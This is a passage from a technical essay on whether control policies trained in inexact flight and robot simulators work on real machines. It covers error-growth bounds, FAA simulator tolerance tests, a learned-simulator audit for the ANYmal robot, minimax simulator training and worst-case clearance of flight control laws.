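| None | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.13 | 26 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 1,378 |

After 10 steps, the four cases are hard to tell apart. After 100 steps, the same step error has led to a difference of 0.2 in one case and possibly 1,378 in another. An engineer who doesn't know the growth factor can therefore learn little about a long flight from a short test.

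The formula assumes a fixed sequence of controls, as in an open-loop test. A policy reacts to the state, so a small difference in state also changes the controls. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) covers this case for deterministic dynamics. If the policy changes its action by at most P units for each unit of difference in state, the growth factor can be as large as K × (1 + P). The paper's bound on the difference in score holds only if γ times this factor is below 1. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, the factor has to stay below about 1.01, so the bound does not hold if differences can grow by 5 percent a step.

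This calculation assumes that every reaction increases the difference, but good policies often reduce it. If the simulated airplane is slightly faster than the real one, a policy that holds a target speed will use less thrust in simulation and more in reality, which brings the two speeds back together. If such corrections turn 5 percent growth into 5 percent shrinkage, the difference never exceeds 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, however long the flight. Feedback is a good reason to expect many policies to work despite simulator errors that these bounds cannot rule out.

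Tolerance tests also do not measure the step error directly. Suppose a simulator stays within 3 knots of the airplane during a 45-second take-off, which is 2,250 steps. If every step were wrong in the same direction and earlier errors neither grew nor shrank, the average step error could be at most about 0.0013 knots. But if the simulator alternated between 3 knots too fast and 3 knots too slow, each step could be wrong by 6 knots and the simulator would still pass. Real simulators are much smoother than that, but the example shows that limiting the total difference along one flight only weakly limits the error at each step. Errors that canceled out in the test may add up on a different flight.

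### Would more tests be enough?

Ross and Bagnell's analysis assumes that the engineer draws test points at random, which allows statistical conclusions about the distribution they come from. The FAA's tests are scripted maneuvers that experts chose, and manufacturers may have adjusted the model to match some of them, so the pass rate is not an estimate of how often the simulator is right.

Even if the tests were random, an optimized policy might spend most of its time in the conditions where the simulator fails. Suppose that the 77 entries on performance and handling were independent random samples of flight conditions and that the simulator passed them all. An engineer could then be 95 percent confident that it would fail in less than 3.8 percent of such conditions. To lower that figure to 1 in 10,000, which was the share of action B in the opening example, the simulator would have to pass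 about 30,000 random tests.

More data also cannot make up for a model that is incapable of matching reality. Ross and Bagnell separate two sources of error, both of which are multiplied by the visit ratio. The first is having too few samples, and this error shrinks as the engineer collects more. The second remains because even the best model of the chosen kind is wrong.

The alternative is to test everywhere. Consider speed, altitude, weight, center of gravity, flap setting, thrust, angle of attack, sideslip, three rates of rotation and elevator position. Ten levels of each of these twelve variables make

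10¹² = 1,000,000,000,000 combinations

A trillion comparisons would take about 32,000 years at one per second. Running many copies of the simulator would not solve this, because each comparison also needs a measurement from the airplane.

A grid also leaves gaps. If the simulator's error is at most τ at a tested point, and the simulator and the airplane each change by at most L per unit of distance, the error at a distance r from that point is at most

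τ + 2 × L × r

For example, suppose that the simulated descent rate is within 20 feet per minute of the real one at 140 knots, and that each rate changes by at most 15 feet per minute per knot. At 144 knots, the error is at most 20 + 2 × 15 × 4 = 140 feet per minute. Near a stall or at touchdown, L, the limit on how quickly each rate can change, can be so large that passing the test tells us almost nothing about the error in nearby conditions.

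Because engineers have a theory of how airplanes fly, they can fit a flight model without testing all trillion combinations. If the airplane's motion were exactly linear in its state and controls, a model with 12 state variables and 4 controls would have 12 × 16 = 192 coefficients, and a few hundred well-chosen measurements could determine them all. Real flight models are not linear, but they combine physical laws with tables that each depend on only a few variables, so they need far less data than the grid suggests. Ross and Bagnell point out that guarantees of this kind rest on the strong assumption that the real system belongs to the class of models the engineer is fitting. That assumption may nearly hold for an airliner in ordinary flight, but it fails in a deep stall if the model leaves out how the airflow separates.

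### When a pass would bound the loss

Dann and colleagues rank several standards for a good simulator. The strictest requires whole simulated flights to match real ones for every policy. A weaker standard requires only the right score for every policy, and the weakest requires the right score only for the best policy. Like the strictest standard, a tolerance test with a time history compares a whole flight, but it uses one recorded sequence of controls instead of every policy. An engineer has to add assumptions to derive a limit on the loss from that one sequence.

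After training, the engineer can check whether the policy stays close to the tests by running it in the simulator and counting its visits to each cell. If the policy's share of time in every cell is at most three times the tests' share, and the error hardly varies within a cell, then the policy's average step error is at most three times that of the tests. The simulation lemma then uses this step error to bound the loss. This check is feasible for a finished policy, but a policy trained without any reason to stay near the tests may well fail it.

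The engineer can also collect new data from the states the policy reaches. Ross and Bagnell propose running each new policy on the real system, adding the results to the data, refitting the model and repeating. Half the data come from the policies and half from the original distribution. The ratio c₁ then disappears from the bound. They tested this on a simulated helicopter in place of a real one. In each of two hovering tasks, the method worked with all three sources of initial data, whereas fitting the model to one source alone worked for only one of the three. The guarantee still depends on finding a model that fits all the collected data.

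If the policy will go beyond the tested conditions, the engineer needs a limit on how quickly the airplane's behavior changes between test points, and tests close enough together for that limit to be useful. Differences between simulation and reality must also grow slowly enough to remain acceptable for the length of the task. Physics can often supply such limits for ordinary flight.

The loss alone can be limited if the simulator never overestimates a policy's score. If every error makes the task harder than it really is, the real score is at least as high as the simulated one, however large the errors are. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* finds a similar asymmetry in its method, where the gap between simulation and reality increases the amount of data needed only if the simulator is optimistic. The regret may still be large, because a simulator that makes the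 task too hard can keep the optimizer from finding the best policy. Chow and colleagues show how to build in this pessimism by subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the simulator may be wrong, but they need a valid limit on the error at every state and action, which tolerance tests do not provide.

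## Experiments on simulator accuracy and policy success

Mathematics shows that an accurate simulator can lead to a bad policy and an inaccurate one to a good policy, but experiments are needed to measure how often each happens. The most direct method is to build many simulators, measure how accurate each one is, train a policy in each, and compare how well the policies perform outside their simulators.

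In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied learned simulators of two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run. In both tasks, a physics program stood in for reality. They trained 1,000 simulators of the cart and 2,400 of the cheetah, and used each one to plan the controls that it predicted would earn the most reward. They measured accuracy by likelihood, the probability a simulator assigned to what actually happened next.

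Simulators that were more accurate on recordings of expert performances tended to lead to higher reward, but accuracy on data from the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship with reward. Accuracy helped mainly in the states that matter for the task, which fits the earlier point that an average error means little without its visit distribution.

The researchers also took one cart simulator that earned a reward of 176, close to the expert level of about 180, and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They changed only the last layer of the network, about 1 percent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that bad simulators exist very close to good ones, but the researchers were looking for a bad one, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces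 them.

Lambert and colleagues call the problem *objective mismatch*. Engineers fit a simulator to predict well, then use it to earn reward, and the two goals can conflict. As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to prediction errors near the expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Simulators trained too close to that path also did worse, because the controller strayed slightly into areas where the simulator had no data. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the later remedies and still considered how best to train such simulators an open question.

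### An audit of a simulator for a walking robot

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes a more detailed test, which ended in November 2026. The robot is ANYmal D, which has four legs and 12 motorized joints. Its learned simulator, the Robotic World Model, predicts 45 quantities, such as joint angles and body speed, 50 times a second. The developers had released the trained simulator, a walking policy, and a recording of 200 seconds of walking.

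Singh, an independent researcher working mostly on a 2017 laptop, had no robot, so Singh built a model of ANYmal D by hand in MuJoCo, a physics program, and tested all the policies there. The developers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 trials, which shows that a competent policy could walk in this model.

#### Policies that left the data

Singh first trained new simulators on the 200-second recording. Policies trained in three of them fell in every run in the physics model, while a policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10 percent of runs. The three policies that always fell had higher simulated scores (5.13, 3.95 and 3.79) than the policy from the released simulator (2.07).

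The failed policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the developers' policy did, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released simulator. The recording contains no falls, so the new simulators had no examples of falls to learn from. At most 0.2 percent of runs in the new simulators ended in a fall, although the same policies fell in all 80 runs in the physics model.

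Singh describes this as model exploitation, and the scores fit that description. But the policies would probably have strayed somewhat from the recorded data even if the optimizer had not exploited the simulators' errors. They were trained to walk at many speeds and turning rates, and only 12.8 percent of those commands were close to any in the recording. These simulators also lacked the penalty for uncertain predictions that the developers use.

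#### Eighteen copies of one simulator

The main experiment started from the released simulator, which was known to produce walking policies. Singh fine-tuned this network (continued its training) on new data from the physics model to produce 18 copies for testing. The copies differed in the number of training steps, the learning rate (how much each step changed the network), and the kind of data.

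Singh then trained two policies in each copy, plus a third if the first two disagreed, and ran all 40 in the physics model. At each moment, a policy earned

exp(−(speed error² + turning error²) / 0.25)

and it earned nothing after a fall. A policy that was off by half a meter per second but turned correctly would score exp(−1), or 0.37. The developers' policy averaged 0.94, and standing still scored 0.07. Singh counted a copy as failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

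| Fine-tuning | Copies tested | Copies that failed | Average scores of the copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released simulator) | – | – | 0.59 |
| 5 steps | 4 | 1 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| 20 or 80 steps | 8 | 8 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| 80 steps at a tenth of the learning rate | 2 | 0 | 0.30 to 0.31 |
| 160 or 320 steps at a tenth of the learning rate | 4 | 4 | 0.05 to 0.12 |

All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the released simulator did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them failed. Singh also checked the three simulators an engineer would have chosen for having the lowest error. All three failed, whether they were chosen by one-step or eight-step error.

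This is strong evidence against choosing a simulator by its short-range error, at least within this family, but weaker evidence against accuracy in general, because eight steps last only 0.16 seconds. Over both 100 steps (2 seconds) and 368 steps (7.4 seconds), only two of the copies were more accurate than the released simulator. Most copies had therefore become better at short predictions but worse at long ones. Choosing by 368-step error would have selected the released simulator and two copies with only five fine-tuning steps. Together, these three scored just 0.07 below the best possible choice.

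The audit also shows how a short test can mislead. Singh removed the smallest 30 percent of the weights from some of the newly trained networks. When predicting one step ahead, these networks kept 90 percent of their advantage over a forecast of no change. At 100 steps they kept 39 percent, and by 368 steps they were worse than that forecast.

#### Running a trusted policy inside the simulator

As a closed-loop test, Singh also ran the developers' walking policy inside each simulator. If a policy that walks well elsewhere stumbles in one of them, something is probably wrong with that simulator.

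A rank correlation of +1 means that a test ranks the simulators in the same order as their policies' walking scores, and −1 means the reverse order. Across the 19 simulators (the released one and its 18 copies), two measurements from the trusted-policy test, how well the policy followed its commands and how much the simulator's five output networks disagreed while the policy walked, had correlations of +0.84 and +0.79. The correlation for eight-step error was about −0.4, so it ranked the simulators partly backward.

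These figures may overstate how well the test works. The trusted policy belongs with the released simulator, and more fine-tuning moved a copy further from that simulator while also making its policies worse, so the test may have measured little more than the copy's distance from the original. The test also needs a policy that engineers already trust, which they may not have for a new machine.

The test also seems unlikely to find rare errors. In the earlier example, a trusted autopilot flying normal approaches would never enter the nose-high region where the simulator is wrong.

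#### Uncertainty estimates in the right order but the wrong size

The released simulator has five output networks that each predict the next state. The five should disagree more in states where data are scarce, so the developers' method subtracts their disagreement from the policy's reward to discourage the policy from visiting those states. The method depends on disagreement being a good indicator of prediction error.

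Over 100 steps, the disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of +0.90 with actual error, but it underestimated their size. If the disagreement were a correct standard deviation, about 68 percent of outcomes would fall within it; only 4.6 percent did. The table shows the factor by which an engineer would have to multiply the disagreement to cover 68 percent of outcomes.

| Steps ahead | Multiplier needed |
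|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 31 |
| 368 | 42 |

The engineer could correct a constant shortfall by increasing the penalty, but one that grows with time is harder to correct, because a penalty that is right for the first step is too weak later. One cause is that the five networks share 89 percent of their parameters and tend to make the same mistakes. Another is that the software feeds their average prediction back to all five, so their separate errors cannot build up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 percent. The developers may have trained the simulator on the same recording that Singh used for these measurements, so its performance on new data could be worse.

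Too much disagreement also caused trouble. In a simulator that Singh trained from scratch on 6 million steps of physics data, the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each simulated run as soon as possible. The runs shrank from 228 steps to 1.

Singh also looked for a signal that could show, during a run, that the simulator had become unreliable. One candidate checked whether the predicted joint angles changed as the predicted joint speeds implied. It was hardly better than chance at identifying the bad steps, because a simulator can produce a wrong state that is internally consistent. Training in a flight simulator with no instructor watching would need a more reliable signal.

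#### How far the audit can be trusted

Singh wrote the rules for judging most of the main comparisons before making the measurements. By those rules, the two primary tests in the 18-copy experiment were inconclusive. The first tested whether a simulator's tendency to amplify small errors ranked the simulators better than one-step error did, and the second tested whether the joint-angle check ranked them better than eight-step error did. The success of the trusted-policy test was a secondary result. The count of 13 failures is descriptive, because Singh set no rule in advance for interpreting it.

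All 19 simulators descend from one network, so they are much less informative than 19 independent ones. Singh also placed many of the tests close to the point where policies stopped walking. With eight compressed copies of the released simulator added to the comparison, error over 100 steps (2 seconds) did rank the 27 simulators to some extent, with a correlation of +0.47 and a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.78.

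The simulators built from scratch are even weaker evidence. One of them predicted the physics model better than the released simulator at 1, 8 and 100 steps, yet the developers' policy fell in 39 percent of its simulated runs. Singh admits to scaling the data badly and to training these simulators on only a small part of the 6 million steps. Their failure may be due more to those mistakes than to their accuracy.

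The study covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and no policy ran on hardware. Even the policies from the released simulator were immature and fell in about a third of their runs. Singh lists nine withdrawn claims and makes most of the code and results public, which counts in the audit's favor, but no other group has reproduced it.

The audit is only suggestive for flight simulators. In both cases, engineers compare a simulator with recordings of competent operation, and an optimizer may then reach conditions outside those recordings. But a flight simulator uses physical equations and tables, whose outputs are less likely than a neural network's to change everywhere after a small adjustment. The FAA's time-history tests also last much longer than 0.16 seconds. A 45-second take-off recording is closer to Singh's 368-step test, which did much better than the short tests.

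### When an inaccurate simulator is good enough

Objective mismatch also suggests that a good policy may not require much accuracy. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) works out which errors are harmless.

Let V(s) be the most reward a policy can expect to earn in reality from state s onward. For each state and action, compare the average of V over the real next states with its average over the simulated next states. If

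average V in reality − average V in the simulator

is the same number for every state and action, then, under some technical conditions, the policy that is best in the simulator is also best in reality. For example, suppose two actions earn the same immediate reward and lead to next states worth 70 and 60 points. A simulator whose next states are worth 80 and 70 points still favors the first action. One whose next states are worth 71 and 75 points favors the wrong one, although its total error is smaller.

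This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Many simulators can satisfy it, including some that contain no randomness even though the real system is random. However, an engineer cannot easily check the condition, because calculating V requires knowing how well the best policy would do in reality.

Anand and colleagues also give an example where the most accurate prediction is not enough to find the best policy. A battery owner buys and sells electricity, and the stored energy also varies randomly by up to 5 percent of capacity per step. The simulator predicts the average outcome exactly but leaves out the variation. Buying energy costs twice what selling it earns, so a good policy often runs the battery down. Selling the last of the charge is safe in the simulator, but in reality about half the random changes would then push the battery below empty, which carries a heavy penalty. The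 policy from the simulator differed greatly from the best one.

The example resembles an airplane flying close to its stall speed to save fuel. A simulator that left out gusts could predict the average airspeed perfectly and still make flying that slowly look safe.

#### Following a target or maximizing a profit

The researchers distinguish *tracking* tasks, such as holding a given speed or position, from *economic* tasks, such as minimizing cost or energy. They argue that a simulator that predicts only averages can be close to optimal for tracking if the dynamics are smooth and the system settles into a narrow range of states. The same is true of some economic tasks, but not of many others.

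This helps to explain why many robots work after training in inexact simulators. A walking robot that follows speed commands has a tracking task and can correct small errors as they arise. An optimizer that minimizes fuel is more likely to approach a limit, where a small error can change which action is best. But the explanation does not cover every success. A racing drone, for example, has to finish as quickly as possible, which looks more like an economic task.

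#### Tuning a simulator by its results

Engineers could adjust a simulator to produce good policies rather than accurate predictions. *Closing the Sim2Real Performance Gap in RL* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy in the simulator. The outer loop runs that policy on the real system and changes the simulator in a way that should make the next policy earn more real reward. The paper's first version demonstrated the method only on two small mathematical examples.

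Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, also tested a small drone that has to hover at a chosen point. The simulator began with half the correct mass, and a policy trained in it hovered in the wrong place. Tuning the simulator made the policy nearly optimal even though the simulated mass settled at another wrong value, so a test of the mass would have rejected a simulator that was good enough for the task.

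The "real" drone was another copy of the same simulation program with the correct mass, so the experiment did not include the many differences between a program and a physical drone. The method also has to run imperfect policies on the real system, which would be dangerous in an airplane. The tuned simulator is good only for the task it was tuned for. Its wrong mass might matter a great deal if an engineer later used it to train a drone to carry cargo.

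### Policies that worked on real machines

Successes on physical robots are the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the audit. Aljalbout and colleagues' survey lists successes with robot hands as well as with the legged robots, arms and racing drones mentioned earlier.

The simulators behind such successes are far from exact. According to the survey, most treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid and simplify how surfaces touch and slip. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under heavy load, so a real motor may deliver less torque than the simulated one. The robots work despite these errors, so not every such error ruins the resulting policy.

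Singh's audit measured a case of the same kind, though in a physics model instead of on hardware. When Singh replayed the recorded joint commands in the model, its motion after 2 seconds was further from the recording than a forecast of no change would have been. Yet the developers' policy, which had not trained in that model, fell only once in 80 runs. Its speed was off by an average of 0.069 meters per second, almost the same as the 0.072 in the original recording. Unlike a replay, a walking policy can correct its errors, and it does so 50 times a second.

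#### What else the engineers relied on

An accurate simulator was seldom the only reason for success. In Muratore and colleagues' experiments with a plate and a cart, for example, randomized training made most of the policies work on the real machines. The engineers did not need to know the exact physical values because this training kept the policies from depending on them.

ANYmal's motors are hard to describe with equations, and the motor model is the least accurate part of the simulator, so engineers have often replaced it with a network trained to imitate the real motors. Singh also reports that Robotic World Model trained policies from recorded data alone, with the penalty for disagreement, and transferred them to a real robot. The penalty apparently helped even though the audit found its size to be badly wrong, so a correct ranking of the errors may be enough to keep a policy near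 the data.

Drone racing also required real data. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann and colleagues recorded flights of the real drone, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulation, and added these differences to the simulator for further training. The policy then beat human champions in real races. The recorded flights were the kind the policy actually flew, which made them more useful than an equal amount of data from gentle flights.

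In 2023, the US Air Force and the defense research agency DARPA flew a full-size aircraft, the X-62A (a modified F-16 fighter), using policies trained in simulation. The flights included mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, and engineers revised the software between flights. The program shows that a policy trained in a simulator can fly a real airplane, even in maneuvers well outside airline service. It did not use a simulator's qualification as a substitute for flight tests.

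#### How much the successes prove

These cases show that an optimizer does not always find an error that ruins its policy, but they do not show how often training in an inexact simulator succeeds. Researchers are more likely to publish successes than failures, and the survey does not count failed attempts. Engineers may also have discarded several policies before finding one that worked.

Most of the confidence in these policies comes from running them on the real machine. This is practical for a small robot, which can fall over many times without much damage, but it gives much less assurance about rare failures. As with random simulator tests, a policy would have to complete about 3 million independent flights without an accident before an engineer could be 95 percent confident that its accident rate in similar conditions is below 1 in a million.

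## Tests and training methods aimed at the worst case

Random trials find rare faults slowly. If a fault appears in one flight in a million, an engineer needs about 690,000 flights for an even chance of seeing it. A search can be much quicker because it uses earlier results to choose the next trial. An optimizer can therefore be a good tool for finding a simulator's faults, as long as someone can check its findings against the real machine. Engineers can also leave the faults in place and restrain the optimizer so that it is less likely to reach or depend on them.

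### A game between a policy and a simulator

Dann and colleagues propose building a simulator through a game between two programs. One picks the policy whose simulated and real scores differ most, and the other corrects the simulator to reduce that difference. The goal of the game is to find the simulator that achieves

min over simulators of max over policies |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here is an invented case with two simulators and two policies. The entries are the differences between simulated and real scores, in points.

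| | Ordinary approach | Floating in with the nose high |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1 | 1 | 150 |
| Simulator 2 | 5 | 8 |

Simulator 1 does better in tests on ordinary approaches, but its score can be wrong by 150 points. Simulator 2's score is wrong by at most 8 points, whichever of the two policies the optimizer selects. The minimax rule selects Simulator 2 because its largest error is smaller.

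Playing the game literally would require knowing the real score of every policy. Dann and colleagues avoid this by changing the reward for the first program's policy. The policy still acts in the real system, but its reward at each step is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's prediction and what the real system does. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then search for the policy that accumulates the most prediction error. In the approach simulator with 1,000 cells, a policy that avoided the faulty cell would receive a reward of 10 per step, and one that spent half its time there would average 1,005.

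Let E be the largest discounted total of error that any policy can collect, and suppose that the value of a state changes by at most L points per unit of distance. Then for every policy

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γ × L × E

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, L is 2 points per knot and E is 5 knots, any policy's two scores differ by at most 9.9 points.

The inequality holds in only one direction, although Dann and colleagues call this result a duality. A policy can accumulate large errors that don't affect its score or that cancel out. The search also gives equal weight to errors that make the simulator too pessimistic and errors that make it too optimistic, although an optimizer would exploit only the optimistic ones. Above all, the guarantee requires the true maximum. If the learning algorithm misses the worst policy, perhaps because the fault appears only after a long sequence of precise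 control movements, its figure for E is too low and the calculated limit may be wrong.

Nobody can compute the Wasserstein distance directly for a complicated machine, so a neural network called the *critic* estimates it. The researchers train the critic to give high scores to real next states and low scores to simulated ones, while limiting how steeply its score can change between nearby states. The estimate is the difference between the two average scores. In each round, the policy runs on the real system and the critic learns from the new data. The researchers then adjust the simulator to reduce the difference and the policy to increase it.

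If the critic wrongly predicts a large error in some region, the policy goes there and the new data correct the mistake. But if it wrongly predicts a small error in a region without data, nothing steers the policy there, and the fault can remain through every round.

#### Experiments with the game

Dann and colleagues first tested the method on a point moving across a plane. A wall with a small gap divides the plane, and a strong wind around the gap pushes the point downward. The initial data came from random movements and hardly covered the gap. The critic identified large errors there, so they collected data around the gap in the next rounds, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

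They then used five simulated machines whose physics changes abruptly, for example at ground contact or joint limits. The initial data contained too few examples from these sensitive regions.

| Machine | Average error, standard training | Average error, minimax | Error in sensitive regions, standard training | Error in sensitive regions, minimax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
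| Reaching arm | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The minimax method cut the error in the sensitive regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. On the pendulum, its average error was higher than that of standard training, so an engineer who compared only averages would have chosen the simulator with larger errors in those regions. However, standard training used only the initial data, while the minimax method could collect more data in the sensitive regions. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of the minimax game from the benefit of better data.

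The game can also become unstable if the newest errors weigh too heavily in training. On the hopper, one version capped the weight of the new data at 3 and another capped it at 10. The sensitive-region error was 0.077 with the cap of 3 and 0.119 with the cap of 10, and results varied more between runs with the higher cap.

Another experiment tested how well policies trained in each simulator performed on the "real" system, which was the physics program MuJoCo. Each method had a million steps on that system to collect data, and the comparison method collected its data with a policy that pursued the ordinary task reward. The researchers then trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator, without any penalty for uncertain predictions. On four tasks (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, controlling a pendulum and reaching with an arm), policies trained in the minimax simulators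 performed nearly as well as possible, while those trained in the comparison simulators failed on three of them.

This comparison is fairer because both methods had the same amount of real data. It also suggests that the choice of data made the difference. The game determined where to collect the data, but for the final simulator Dann and colleagues used a second model, fitted to that data by ordinary likelihood.

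#### Collecting data where the simulator is wrong

Dann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can collect data from the real system during the search. Crashes in MuJoCo do no damage, but in aviation this assumption is a serious obstacle. A million steps at 50 steps a second take about 5.6 hours, and a test airplane would spend much of that time in the conditions where the simulator's predictions are least accurate, probably including deep stalls with large sideslip. Belcastro's *Validation of Safety-Critical Systems for Aircraft Loss-of-Control Prevention and Recovery* describes the experimental methods for such high-risk conditions as very limited.

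A wind tunnel could supply some of the data. Engineers can set a model in the tunnel at almost any angle, much as the program in the experiment with five machines could sample any state without first having to reach it. But the forces on a small model may differ from those on the airplane, especially near the stall.

The researchers' implementation searches less widely than their theory describes. It adds the ordinary task reward to the error reward so that the search does not waste data on cases such as a robot tumbling after it has fallen. This is a sensible way to save data, but the task reward comes from the real system, where the policy that floats toward the runway would earn very little. Too much weight on the task reward could therefore steer the search away from the exploit that an engineer most needs to find.

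A small recording of a policy failing on the real machine may be enough for a useful correction. In *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Tan (2021) kept the simulator's physical equations but let a neural network set the friction and motor strength according to the robot's state. A second network learned to tell simulated movements from recorded ones, and the simulator learned to produce movements that this network could not distinguish from the recordings. With less than 10 minutes of data from a soft floor, the method produced much better policies for a hopping robot and a four-legged one. The researchers had little access to robots in 2020, so they used a second simulator in place of the real machines. The data came from the old policy, so the retrained one may reach states that the recording does not cover.

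### How aircraft makers search for the worst case

Aircraft makers already use optimizers to look for worst cases when they test a *flight control law*, the software that turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. Before anyone flies it, the manufacturer has to show by calculation and simulation that the airplane stays stable and controllable throughout the permitted range of speeds, altitudes, weights and other conditions, a process engineers call *clearance*.

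According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on a European clearance project, Airbus at the time relied mainly on grids and random sampling. *Optimization Based Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Varga, Hansson and Puyou, 2012) presents an alternative for civil aircraft, where an optimizer looks for the combination of conditions that violates a requirement most severely.

An earlier study shows how this works. Varga (2002), in *Optimisation-Based Clearance*, examined a model of a fighter and its control law. One requirement concerned the gain g, in decibels, and the phase φ, in degrees, which describe how strongly and how late the control loop responds to an oscillation. At a gain of 0 and a phase of −180 degrees, the loop's own corrections keep the oscillation going. The loop has to stay well away from that point, so Varga drew an ellipse around it:

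d = (g / 4.5)² + ((φ + 180) / 35)² − 1

If d is negative, the loop is inside the ellipse. For example, a gain of 3 decibels and a phase of −155 degrees give a d of about −0.05, which is just inside. The optimizer varies the uncertain properties of the aircraft to make d as low as possible. The official forbidden region has corners, which would disrupt a search that follows slopes, so Varga searched with the smooth ellipse and judged the results against the official region.

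The grid used two values of each of the six uncertain properties. This gave 64 combinations for each of 408 flight conditions, or 26,112, less those the aircraft could not fly. The grid took about 7 hours and the fastest search about 6.5, and both rejected almost the same flight conditions, so the optimizer had hardly any advantage with so few properties.

The full set had more than twice as many properties. Varga estimated that the grid would take about 500 times as long, or nearly five months. The search took 15 hours and rejected many more flight conditions. At two of the eight combinations of speed and height, the highest angle of attack that passed fell from at least 30 degrees to 24 degrees at one and 23 at the other. The grid had missed these failures mainly because varying every property would have taken too long, and less because of gaps between its points.

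A search can also miss the worst case. Methods that follow slopes are fast but may stop at a point that is worse only than its neighbors. The chapter *Worst-case parameter search based clearance using parallel nonlinear programming methods* in *Optimization Based Clearance of Flight Control Laws* addresses this with global optimization and uses parallel computing to keep the computing time practical.

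If a search finds a violation, the control law certainly fails at that point in the model, but finding none shows that the region is safe only if the optimizer found the worst point. CORDIS also describes methods that can prove a whole region safe at once. A region may still be safe if the proof fails, and a successful proof can still give the wrong answer because it uses a simplified model of the aircraft.

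#### Why clearance does not validate the model

Engineers can also include the pilot's control movements in the search. In *Computation of Worst-Case Pilot Inputs for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, Menon, Bates and Postlethwaite searched for the most damaging combination of control movements and aircraft properties. This resembles an optimizer exploring a simulator with unusual control movements, but it checks whether the model meets a requirement, not whether it matches a real airplane.

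The search can vary only the properties that engineers list, within the ranges they choose. In NASA's wind-tunnel tests, the rudder lost about two-thirds of its effectiveness by 30 degrees angle of attack. If engineers allowed the rudder to be at most 10 percent stronger or weaker than in the model, even a perfect search would never test such a loss.

An engineer could also replace the control law with a trained policy and search for conditions where it fails. This would help find policies that cannot cope with gusts or unusual weights, but a policy that exploits errors in the model could still pass. In the faulty approach simulator, the floating airplane reaches the runway, so the search would find nothing wrong unless the engineer had listed the loss of lift as an uncertainty.

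Belcastro writes that simulations for research on preventing loss of control have to represent extreme conditions, and that engineers must validate those simulations too. She also warns that the industry's usual combination of linear analysis and random simulation does not always reveal problems at high angles of attack. Her example is the "falling leaf", an out-of-control motion of the F/A-18 fighter. Engineers therefore have reason to improve their methods of analysis as well as their models.

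### Searching for the input that separates model and machine

Conformance testing compares a model with the system it represents, or with another model, by giving both the same inputs. For a control sequence u, define the difference as

D(u) = max over t of |x_sim(t) − x_air(t)|

A flight simulator's tolerance test calculates the difference D(u) between the simulator's response and the aircraft's for one recorded sequence of control inputs, u. In a worst-case version of conformance testing, an optimizer changes u to make D(u) as large as possible. The resulting sequence can then be added to the test guide or used as a starting point for correcting the simulator.

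Trying every sequence is impractical. With two controls, three positions for each and one change per second, there are 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, 10-second sequences. The optimizer instead starts with a few, keeps those with the largest differences and changes them slightly.

The definition of a mismatch often needs a tolerance in time as well as in value. If the airplane touches down after 12.0 seconds and the simulator after 12.1, the loads on their wheels may differ enormously for a tenth of a second, although the two landings are nearly the same. The optimizer would concentrate on touchdowns like this one if there were no timing tolerance, but it would miss a real delay in the controls if the tolerance were too large.

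The largest difference the search finds is a lower limit on the worst-case error. If the simulator's speed differs from the airplane's by 30 knots in one sequence, the worst-case error is at least 30 knots. To set an upper limit, the engineer needs tests that are close enough together and a known limit on how quickly the error can change between them.

Each value of D(u) also requires a flight of the real airplane, and the search moves toward flights that are less and less predictable. Comparing the training simulator with the manufacturer's engineering simulator is cheaper, and both can run millions of times, so the search can be thorough. But like the FAA's tests against engineering-simulator data, this comparison cannot reveal a mistake in the manufacturer's model.

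An optimizer would also not necessarily exploit a large D(u), because it may lower the score or belong to a sequence that no sensible policy would use. For a first check on a trained policy, an engineer can limit the search to sequences close to those the policy produces. This makes the result much more informative about that policy but much less so about the next one.

### Noise and randomized parameters

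Other methods try to make a policy less dependent on the simulator's faults without finding those faults. Jakobi and colleagues (1995) added random noise to a robot's sensors and motors during training. In a review, Muratore and colleagues credit them with arguably the first successful transfer of a robot controller from simulation to reality.

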